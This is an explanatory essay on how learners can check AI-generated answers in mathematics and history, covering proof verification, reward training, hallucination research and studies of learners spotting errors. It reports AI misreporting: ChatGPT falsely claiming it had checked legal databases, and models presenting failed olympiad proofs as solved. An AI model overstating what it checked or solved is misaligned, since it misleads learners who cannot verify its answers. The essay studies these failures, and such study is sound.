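# Trusting AI-generated answers a learner cannot check: mathematics and history compared

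## What it takes to check an answer in mathematics and in history

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in almost every subject that schools and universities teach. Many of the people asking are learners who do not yet know enough to judge the answers, and a wrong answer usually reads about as well as a right one. Whether a learner can check an answer depends partly on the subject. Mathematics often has a test that works on an answer from any source, while history often does not, though both subjects have many exceptions.

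Suppose a student asks a model for the integral of x cos x, and the model answers x sin x + cos x + C. The student may not know how to derive this, but can check it by differentiating, because differentiation undoes integration. The derivative of x sin x is sin x + x cos x, and the derivative of cos x is −sin x. The sines cancel, leaving x cos x. If the model had got one sign wrong and answered x sin x − cos x + C, the derivative would have been x cos x + 2 sin x, and the student would have caught the error within a minute.

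The other question is why the First World War began. Suppose the answer claims that Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, that Germany had promised its support about three weeks earlier, and that German leaders accepted the risk of a wider war because they feared Russia's growing strength. The student can look up the date in any encyclopedia. Checking the promise takes more work, but the German chancellor's telegram to Vienna of 6 July is available in print and in English translation, and a student who knows to look for it can read it. Historians who have spent careers with the relevant letters and minutes still disagree about how much fear of Russia influenced the decision, and the student has no check comparable to differentiating the answer to the mathematics question.

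### Own checks and delegated checks

A check is any procedure that a wrong answer is more likely to fail than a right one. This definition is deliberately loose, so that it covers crude tests as well as differentiation, which every wrong answer fails if the student differentiates correctly. For example, the curve x cos x stays below 0.6 between 0 and π/2, an interval about 1.57 wide, so the area under it must be less than 1. The right formula gives an area of about 0.57, and the one with the wrong sign gives about 2.57. This test is still a check even though some wrong formulas would pass it.

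Judging whether an answer sounds expert is hardly a way to check it. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus points out that human writers who are fluent in a field's language tend to know something about the field. Chatbots can be fluent without that knowledge because they are trained to produce text that looks like what experts write. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may be no better. Magnus recalls a lawyer who in 2023 asked ChatGPT whether the court cases in its output were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, but it had no way to consult those databases, and the cases did not exist. Many newer chatbots can search for sources, so the example is dated. Still, a learner cannot use a chatbot's reassurance to check an answer if the chatbot would give it whether the answer was right or wrong.

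A check is an own check when the learner carries it out and understands it, as with the derivative, and a delegated check when the learner trusts the result of a check done by another person or a program. A student who types the integral into a computer algebra program is delegating. A student who looks up 28 July 1914 is mostly delegating too, because comparing two dates is easy but the student has to trust the encyclopedia's editors for one of them. Own checks in the full sense are rarer in history than they first appear, since even someone who reads the chancellor's telegram in English relies on an archivist and a translator.

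Delegating a check to a tool can also go wrong even when the tool works well. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking AI-produced research, distinguishes between the claim an author makes, what a tool actually runs, and the tool's verdict. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on its input, but it can't check whether that input matches the claim. A student who means x cos x but types x cos(x²) will get a correct verdict about the wrong function.

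### Finding an answer and checking it

The student could check the integral without being able to find it, and a great deal of mathematics works this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in Nautilus' *What If Solving Math Problems Were as Easy as Checking Solutions* (2015), reminds readers of school algebra, where plugging the teacher's answer into the equations was easier than coming up with it. The British website Maths Careers uses the number 1,005,973. Someone who looks for its prime factors by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on in order needs 168 divisions before one comes out exactly, at 997. Someone who already has the answer, 997 × 1009, needs one multiplication. (Making sure that 997 and 1009 are themselves prime takes a few more small divisions, by the eleven primes up to 31.)

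With larger numbers the gap becomes enormous. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a set of public code-breaking challenges. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the search may have taken at least seven months, and Lu disclosed almost nothing about his method beyond a claim, possibly a joke, that he used pencil and paper. Checking the factor doesn't depend on knowing the method, because a computer that can handle long numbers does the division at once. A learner can also check the last three digits by hand, using the two factors printed in full in John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored*. They end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 = 220,199, which ends in 199, as RSA-260 does. This check would usually catch a mistake in the last three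 digits of either factor, but it cannot detect one in the first 127.

Mathematical answers vary in how easy they are to check. A learner can check that x = 2 solves x³ = 3x + 2 by substituting it and getting 8 on both sides. Checking that no other positive number works requires an argument, because nobody can substitute infinitely many numbers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar point with mazes. If a program draws a path through a maze, a person can trace it in seconds. If the path turns out to be illegal, however, the maze may still have a way through. And a path to one exit does little to show which of three exits is nearest.

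Fok and Weld think this explains why AI explanations so often fail to improve people's decisions. They sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let a person verify its answer. In the five tasks where it did, the person and the AI together always did better than either alone. The pair showed no such gain in the 21 tasks where it didn't. The other three tasks were ambiguous because people did just as well without the explanation, when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tasks, so this evidence is suggestive and not a clean test of their theory.

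Albert Einstein's birthplace is one of their examples of an easily verified answer. A single sentence naming Ulm in a trustworthy biography is enough. Many historical answers are like that, but history also has negative claims, the equivalent of "no other positive number works". To confirm that nobody in Vienna in July 1914 warned of war with Russia, a researcher would have to read everything anyone there wrote down, and still wouldn't know what people said in conversation.

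Longer historical answers, by contrast, tend to take more time to check than to generate. A model generates three paragraphs on the July crisis in seconds, and a student might need days to trace every claim in them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes this imbalance in scientific publishing, where an author puts in the effort of setting out an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it must put in effort too. For the same reason, a historical answer that gives an archive, a volume and a page is preferable to one that gives only a conclusion, assuming the reference is real.

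### Four questions about checking

People who ask whether anyone can check an answer may mean any of four things:

1. Is there a test that would settle the matter?
2. Does the evidence that the test needs still exist?
3. Can this learner get at the evidence?
4. Can this learner judge it?

For the integral, the answer to every question is yes if the student knows how to differentiate. If the student does not, only the last answer changes. For the account of German fears in 1914, the answer to the first question is no, because no agreed test would settle whether the account is right, however many documents the student could read.

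Sometimes the evidence needed to check a historical answer has been lost. The 1841 census return for a particular Irish cottage would show who lived there, but a fire at the Public Record Office in Dublin in 1922 destroyed nearly all of that year's returns. If a model generates a list of names and ages for the cottage, a learner has no return to check it against unless someone copied the entry before the fire. Plenty of other evidence survives but is out of a learner's reach, in a private collection or behind a publisher's paywall. Some evidence is easy to find but hard to judge. A photograph of the parish register that records William Shakespeare's baptism is online, but the entry is in Latin and in handwriting that most people today cannot read.

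These questions should be kept separate because they have different remedies. Scanning a document makes it easier to access, and a transcription or a course in old handwriting helps the learner judge it. None of these helps if a return has burned. A model can also transcribe the register, but the learner would then have to check the transcription as well as the original answer.

The list resembles one that psychologists drew up for human groups. Fok and Weld describe work from 1980 by Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos on when a group member with the right answer can win over the others. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to solve the problem within it. Members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and the one who did must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. In later experiments on mathematical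 problems, one member with the right answer was enough. Access to the evidence is not a separate condition, presumably because people working on a puzzle together, unlike a learner asking about 1914, have it in front of them.

Judgement is also where learners differ most. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner needs to sort usable AI output from the rest. They argue that this burden is greatest for weaker students, because sorting requires the knowledge they lack. Someone else can take on the checking. Dang and Nguyen studied 170 students in two year groups of a first-year economics course, where a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides against the lecture slides and readings before any student saw them. Access to the material was associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of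 50, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth. This result is consistent with their argument but does not establish it, because the study cannot separate the effect of the tutor's checking from the effect of having extra revision material.

### What a proof rests on, and what a historical claim rests on

A mathematical proof starts from assumptions its readers accept and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from what came before. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two Beautiful Proof Methods* (2024), an expert who reads a proof carefully should be able to find any mistake in it.

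The proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to give in full. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by some prime, so the list is missing at least one prime. Therefore, no finite list contains every prime.

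Everything a reader needs to check the proof is on the page, apart from some arithmetic. Philosophers call such a proof transferable. *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro, 2023) defines the term to mean that a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem from the proof and prior knowledge alone. The reader does not have to trust the author, whether that is a professor or a language model. But even if readers can recheck a proof, it is possible that no one has done so carefully enough. D'Alessandro discusses proofs that mathematicians accept even though they contain real mistakes, which other experts could repair without developing much new mathematics.

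A historical claim rests on evidence outside the text that states it. The most direct evidence comes from primary sources, which are documents or objects from the time in question, or accounts by people who took part. Secondary sources are later works that describe and interpret primary ones, such as a modern biography. The same source can be either, depending on the question. A schoolbook from 1920 is a secondary source on the outbreak of the First World War but a primary source on what schools taught in 1920. Historical claims also rest on inference. The Stratford register, which survives in a copy from around 1600, records Shakespeare's baptism on 26 April 1564, but it does not record the birthday people celebrate, 23 April. That date is a guess based on the custom of baptising babies within a few days of birth, and it was probably also chosen because Shakespeare died on 23 April and because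 it is St George's Day.

The argument about primes appears in Euclid's *Elements*, from around 300 BC. No manuscript in Euclid's own hand survives, but this doesn't affect the proof. Anyone can still go through the steps, and if every copy vanished, a good student could work the argument out again. A historian who wants to know exactly what Euclid wrote has to compare copies that scribes made centuries later. No amount of skill can recreate the lost original, and a plausible version generated by a model would only make the historian's task harder.

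Even so, the easiest cases in history are far easier to check than the hardest in mathematics. With a photograph of the register and a printed guide to the handwriting, a patient learner can confirm the date of Shakespeare's baptism in an afternoon. A hard case in mathematics is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. No readable paper came with it, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Reading that at ten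 pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, would take more than sixteen years. For now, professors of number theory have to rely on a delegated check of this proof, as schoolchildren do.

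## How automatic marking in training affects errors in mathematics and history

Developers also use checks to train models, before any learner asks a question. When a program can mark answers, developers can train a model on a huge number of questions without anyone reading its attempts. Programs can mark answers in much of mathematics and answers about historical facts such as dates, but they mostly can't mark explanations of why something happened.

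Training usually starts with pretraining, which produces a base model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. One post-training method is reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

### How a program marks a model's attempts

Suppose a developer has a competition problem whose answer is 204. Training on it goes roughly like this:

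1. The model writes eight solutions. They differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with 204 and gives 1 point if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right solutions get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that the text of the solutions with positive scores becomes slightly more likely, and the text of the others slightly less.
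5. The software moves on to another problem.

This is a simplified version of GRPO, a widely used method. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore want problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Marking the competition problem requires an answer key, but marking the integral of x cos x does not, because a program can check the model's answer by differentiating it. The blog post *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes these two cases. The difference matters to a learner, who usually has no answer key.

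The marking program checks only the final answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, and would earn full marks. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. Over many problems, bad methods should lose more points than good ones, but a method that usually gives the right answer can remain after training even if it does not prove the answer.

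### Why historical explanations are hard to mark

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The "asymmetry" is the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it. For example, prime factors are easy to verify, while long essays are hard to verify. Wei therefore expects AI to develop unevenly and become much better at tasks that are easy to verify.

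According to Wei, five properties make a task suitable for training. People agree on what a good solution is, verifying one takes seconds, and a computer can verify many at once. The verdict closely follows the solution's real quality, and it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse. Most popular AI tests have the first four properties but not the fifth, because each answer is either right or wrong.

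Some historical claims can be marked automatically, such as the claim that Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. But historians disagree about whether German leaders accepted a wider war because they feared Russia, so there is no agreed answer to mark against. A developer could copy one historian's verdict into an answer key and have a program mark thousands of essays a minute against it, but the model would then be learning to agree with that historian.

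Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify, as an answer key does for a competition problem. This would help with parts of a history essay, since a program could, for example, search digitised letters for every quotation. But an essay with genuine quotations could still pass even if its conclusion were unsupported.

The remaining option is to have people or another model score whole essays, but the score then depends on what the grader notices. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a blog post sceptical that verification is usually easy, argues that most household goods have faults that buyers overlook because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A grader who has not read the July 1914 documents may likewise fail to notice that an essay leaves out a telegram, and reward its confident style.

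Wei's claim is a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei notes that AI has so far solved most tests researchers have proposed, and that nearly all of these were easy to verify. But Wei also says that a test without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves too few hard-to-verify tests to determine how much slower progress on them has been.

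### Correct answers with faulty proofs

In early 2025, models were much better at the part of mathematics that programs could mark than at the rest. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for example, asks only for whole-number answers. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) reproduces figures showing that OpenAI's o3 scored 89% on the AIME, compared with 84% for the top 1% of human entrants and 70% for DeepSeek-R1.

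The USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave its six problems to eleven models, four times each, and had former olympiad contestants grade the answers. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, scored 30%. The original DeepSeek-R1 and six others scored below 5%. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but these models almost always claimed to have solved it. The researchers mention only two exceptions, both attempts by o3.

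Petrov and colleagues also found traces of the training method in the models' proofs. Developers commonly tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models included boxes in proofs that needed none. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number met a problem's conditions, but then boxed only the number 2.

The USAMO is also a harder contest than the AIME, so the drop in scores doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by checking the proofs that came with correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were about equally good at final answers, but when the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Marking only final answers therefore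 doesn't necessarily lead to bad proofs, but a developer who looks only at those marks won't see the difference in proof quality between models.

The full corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, and 13 human judges marked 43% of them correct. This is not the models' usual success rate, because the researchers chose competitions on which they expected models to succeed about half the time. More worrying for learners, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission of failure, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114.

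Models have become much better since then. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in which a proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used reinforcement learning to train openly available models to write proofs in ordinary language. Their system scored 30 points out of 42 at the same olympiad, which reached the gold-medal threshold.

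The best models have also become less likely to present a failed attempt as a success. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which a model must try to prove a claim that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so a grader can mark the response without following the mathematics. None of the 168 responses by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the August 2026 questions claimed a proof. In 77 responses the model identified the claim as false, and in the other 91 it said that it could not prove the claim. On a companion test with final answers, it got 13 questions wrong and presented all 13 answers as guesses.

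Not every current model does this. A model that always said it could not prove the claim would score 66.7% on BrokenArXiv. On the October questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 58.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. Gemini 4 Argon got 83% of that month's final-answer questions right, so a learner can't assume that a model that is good at mathematics will also admit when it is stuck.

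BrokenArXiv in effect provides a way to mark models for honesty, and some evidence suggests that developers can train on questions like these. Dekoninck and colleagues generated almost 6,000 questions from older papers using the same method as for their tests, had a larger model answer them, and trained a small model on the answers. The small model improved by 10.6 percentage points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. Developers can also mark proofs better than they could in early 2025. Models now judge proofs in ordinary language far more accurately, and Lean can check every step of a formal proof, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

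### Why models state false facts fluently

Historical facts pose a different problem from proofs, because nobody can work out a person's birthday by reasoning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate the difference with two questions. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. DeepSeek-V3 also gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, though it was told to answer only if it knew.

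The paper proves that a base model will make errors of this second kind even if its training text contains no mistakes. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that, in a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

Suppose the training text states the birthdays of historical people 100 million times. Of these statements, 80 million are about people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, such as Napoleon. The other 20 million are each about someone whose birthday appears only once, such as a shopkeeper with one obituary in a local newspaper. Statements that appear once therefore make up 20% of the total. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new birthday questions drawn from the same mix of well-known and obscure people will concern someone whose birthday is not in the training text.

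A base model imitates its training text, in which obituaries give dates and rarely say "I don't know". So it produces a date for the unknown person too, and is right about one time in 365. The result is an error rate of about 20% overall. The exact theorem subtracts some small corrections, which come to about 2 percentage points with these numbers, so the error rate is at least 18%. This assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur in the text. Pretraining tends to produce such models. (An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a simpler version that did not cover questions or admissions of ignorance.)

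The 20% is an average. The risk is much lower for a learner asking about Napoleon and much higher for one researching ancestors in a small village. The model writes both answers in the same style, which it learned from millions of examples.

Post-training, which comes after the base model is built, could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it has no good answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

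OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion article, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The model o4-mini gave more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it was also wrong about three times as often. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. A learner who cannot check the answers would be far better off with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

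Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalties for wrong answers in a test's instructions. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 9 for a wrong one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance would lose 3 points on average by guessing, so it should respond "I don't know". This is straightforward for dates but much harder for disputed explanations, because nobody can calculate the right penalty for overconfidence without first agreeing on how strong the evidence is.

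### A model that registers invented history but does not say so

A base model may contain some information about whether a statement is true and still not express doubt. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the written language of China's old histories and classics. They stopped after pretraining, so nobody had rewarded the model for admitting ignorance.

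They then gave the model 92 descriptions of real events and 92 of invented ones, and measured how poorly it predicted each text. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. Perplexity averaged 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones, or 2.39 times as high. It was highest, at 132.8, for descriptions that added a fictional deed to a real event.

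The model's answers did not reflect this difference. It expressed doubt in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones, whereas a learner would want more doubt on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers think this is because ministers in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of courtesy and then answer confidently. When a prompt described the envoy Zhang Qian returning from India and presenting the art of flight, the model continued with "The Emperor was greatly pleased."

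Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on seven more models, English and Japanese, bringing the total to eight. Six of the eight assigned measurably lower probability to invented history than to real history, but none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions.

These results call for caution because some of the invented events, like the one about flight, would surprise even a reader who knew nothing about Chinese history, so the perplexity gap may partly measure general implausibility. The researchers counted doubt by searching for set phrases, and they call the difference between 3.5% and 8.3% only suggestive because it comes from successive snapshots of one training run. All eight models were also very small by current standards. Still, the study supports the idea that models learn to admit ignorance mainly when something in training rewards it.

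### Whether search and better reasoning close the gap

For short factual questions in history, this account is largely out of date. It mostly describes models from 2025, and current models can search the web and generally reason better.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test how many facts a model recalls and whether it can identify questions it can't answer correctly. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. During 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra reached 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% of its answers correct. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, Fable 5.1 still got about 24 questions in 100 wrong. Artificial Analysis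 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% correct on a newer version of the test.

The same site gives a "hallucination rate" of 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains that the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. If a model gets 79 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 4% means about one wrong answer among the other 21. A rate of 86%, which the post reports for GPT-5.5, means 18. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the newer version, 8%.

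Developers' own figures also need careful reading. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI also revised the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. It told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Astra was a clear improvement on either set of numbers, but a learner shouldn't read much into the difference between 2% and 4%.

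Search should help most with facts that are rare in the training text but easy to find online, such as the date of a minor treaty. It can't recover the census returns that burned in Dublin in 1922. OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or its skill at search and reasoning, because some questions have no available answer. The newest figures suggest that the best models increasingly tell the user when this is the case.

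None of these figures measures historical interpretation, because they all come from questions whose answers somebody could mark. A model with search can read the chancellor's telegram and three rival histories of the July crisis, which is better than working from memory. It must still decide how much weight each deserves, and developers have no answer key for training that judgement. The honesty GPT-6 Astra showed about proofs may carry over to history, or stronger reasoning may help models weigh evidence better. A low error rate on dates and names would be weak evidence for either, since a model can get every date in July 1914 right and still overstate how much Germany's leaders feared Russia.

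## How often learners notice errors, and how much a passed check is worth

Current models make fewer errors than the models of 2025, but they still make some, and the learner often has to catch them. A check's detection rate is the share of wrong answers it catches. If a chatbot gives a student 20 wrong answers and the student spots 3 of them by reading carefully, careful reading has a detection rate of 15%. Learners caught about that share in the best-known experiment on this question.

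### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the main figures. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course. They could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they wished. Each chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

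On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made none.

The button may slightly undercount the errors learners noticed, because someone who distrusted an answer and quietly ignored it would count as having missed the error. But if many learners had done that, their scores would probably not have fallen so far. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random, so some of the gap in scores could come from other differences between the groups, though a gap of about 35 percentage points would take a large difference to explain.

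Learners missed many errors even though a textbook was one click away. Some missed them because they looked further only when an answer conflicted with what they already knew. Suppose a chatbot claims that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the result is due to luck. This common mistake misstates the definition, which is that if there were no real effect, a result at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time. Any decent textbook would settle the matter, but a beginner who knows nothing about p-values would notice no conflict and so have no reason to open one. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Those who trusted it less reported its errors correctly more often.

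People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. The drop in scores was larger among women and among learners who knew less statistics to begin with. Since these are different groups, missing an error and doing worse because of it may be partly separate problems. Li suggests withholding chatbots while students are first learning a concept and introducing them later, when students know the basics and are revising for a test.

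### Shorter answers and constant warnings

In a follow-up experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether two changes to the chatbot's design would help. When the chatbot gave shorter answers, learners caught more of the errors that involved faulty logic. They did not consult other resources any more often, so the improvement probably came from having less text to read.

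The other version expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. This makes sense, because learners can't use a warning on every answer to decide which ones to doubt. The warning lowers trust in all of them, and a learner who stops using the chatbot also loses its correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make expressions of uncertainty more credible. A model that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong would be much more useful. GPT-6 Astra comes closer to this, because it labelled its wrong answers on one mathematics test as guesses.

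General warnings from a teacher have a similar weakness, because a student who worries about errors in general can still miss a specific one. Most of the Greek secondary students in *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (2026) believed that GPT-4o never made errors. A lesson on its limits corrected that belief and left them considerably worried about whether to trust it.

### Engineering students who judged each answer

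People can do far better than 15% under other conditions. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to basic physics questions. Two were right and two were wrong, and each came with a brief rationale. The students had to say, without using AI tools, whether each was correct.

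| Solution | Correct? | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | No | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | No | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Yes | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Yes | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected a wrong solution 70 times out of 76, a detection rate of 92%. They also rejected a right solution 16 times out of 76, or 21%. Both numbers matter because a student who rejected every solution would have a detection rate of 100% without learning which solutions were right.

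There are several possible reasons for the gap between 92% and 15%. The engineering students had all taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the two subjects. The survey asked them whether each solution was correct, and half were wrong. The statistics learners were trying to finish their practice problems, often on unfamiliar topics, and had to decide for themselves when to be suspicious. That is closer to how most people use a chatbot. The 92% is also based on only two wrong solutions, so it could easily have been different with two others.

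The students were about as confident when their judgements were wrong as when they were right. Students who used AI more often tended to judge fewer solutions correctly (a correlation of −0.36). Those who were more confident in their ability to detect errors also tended to do worse, but that correlation was weaker and could be due to chance. These correlations, from 38 students at one university, cannot show that using AI makes people worse at judging it.

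Knowledge of the subject seems to help a great deal in noticing errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations between people and language models. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Most people could not have done this, because the errors in the conversations were mostly plausible, such as slightly inexact numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Strong opinions can lead people to reject correct answers, as when another user asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

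### Errors in feedback on a statistics exam

Errors planted for an experiment may differ from those that models make on their own. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined errors that were not planted. In January 2024, 70 students on an introductory statistics course in Munich took a mock exam of 38 exercises, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on their answers. The software gave GPT-4 the correct solutions, which should have made the task easy.

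One researcher read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and another checked those the first had flagged. They found errors in 167 (6.99%), using a broad definition of error that included anything likely to mislead or confuse a first-semester student.

Of the 167 errors, 137 were in feedback to students who had got an exercise wrong. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers. The students who most needed an explanation were therefore about four times as likely to receive a faulty one, and they were presumably also the least able to recognise it.

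Some of these errors were easy to notice. Ten students correctly answered that people spent an extra 0.3021 euros on holidays for each additional euro of household income. GPT-4 marked them wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents, probably because the lecturers' solution was written that way. In another exercise, a variable was 1 for households with children and 0 for households without. In 30 pieces of feedback, GPT-4 treated it as the number of children, and nothing in the wording shows that this is a mistake. A student who accepts it will think the result describes the effect of each extra child, when it compares households with and without children.

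Herklotz and colleagues worry more about errors like the second one, because students can absorb them without any sign that something is wrong. They did not measure how many errors students noticed. But in a survey at the end of the course, 93% of those who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as useful, so the errors hadn't put many of them off.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer tutoring systems seem to make far fewer mistakes. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in UK classrooms supervised the messages that Google's LearnLM drafted for students and flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One of the five gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor changed to 3. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Munich researchers counted anything misleading, and some of LearnLM's drafts asked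 questions such as "Can you show me how you got that answer?", which leave less room for error than a full explanation. But a large part of the difference is probably real.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to teach people which kinds of question a model gets wrong, so that they know when to be careful. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier taught people the weak spots of GPT-3.5, but those people answered no more questions correctly with the model's help than before. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

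They give two main reasons. First, the descriptions of the model's weak spots came from an automatic method that turned out to be rather imprecise. Second, the earlier study measured whether people got the final answer right. A person can learn that the model is bad at algebra and still get an algebra question wrong because they are bad at algebra too. A learner who can't check an answer is often in this position.

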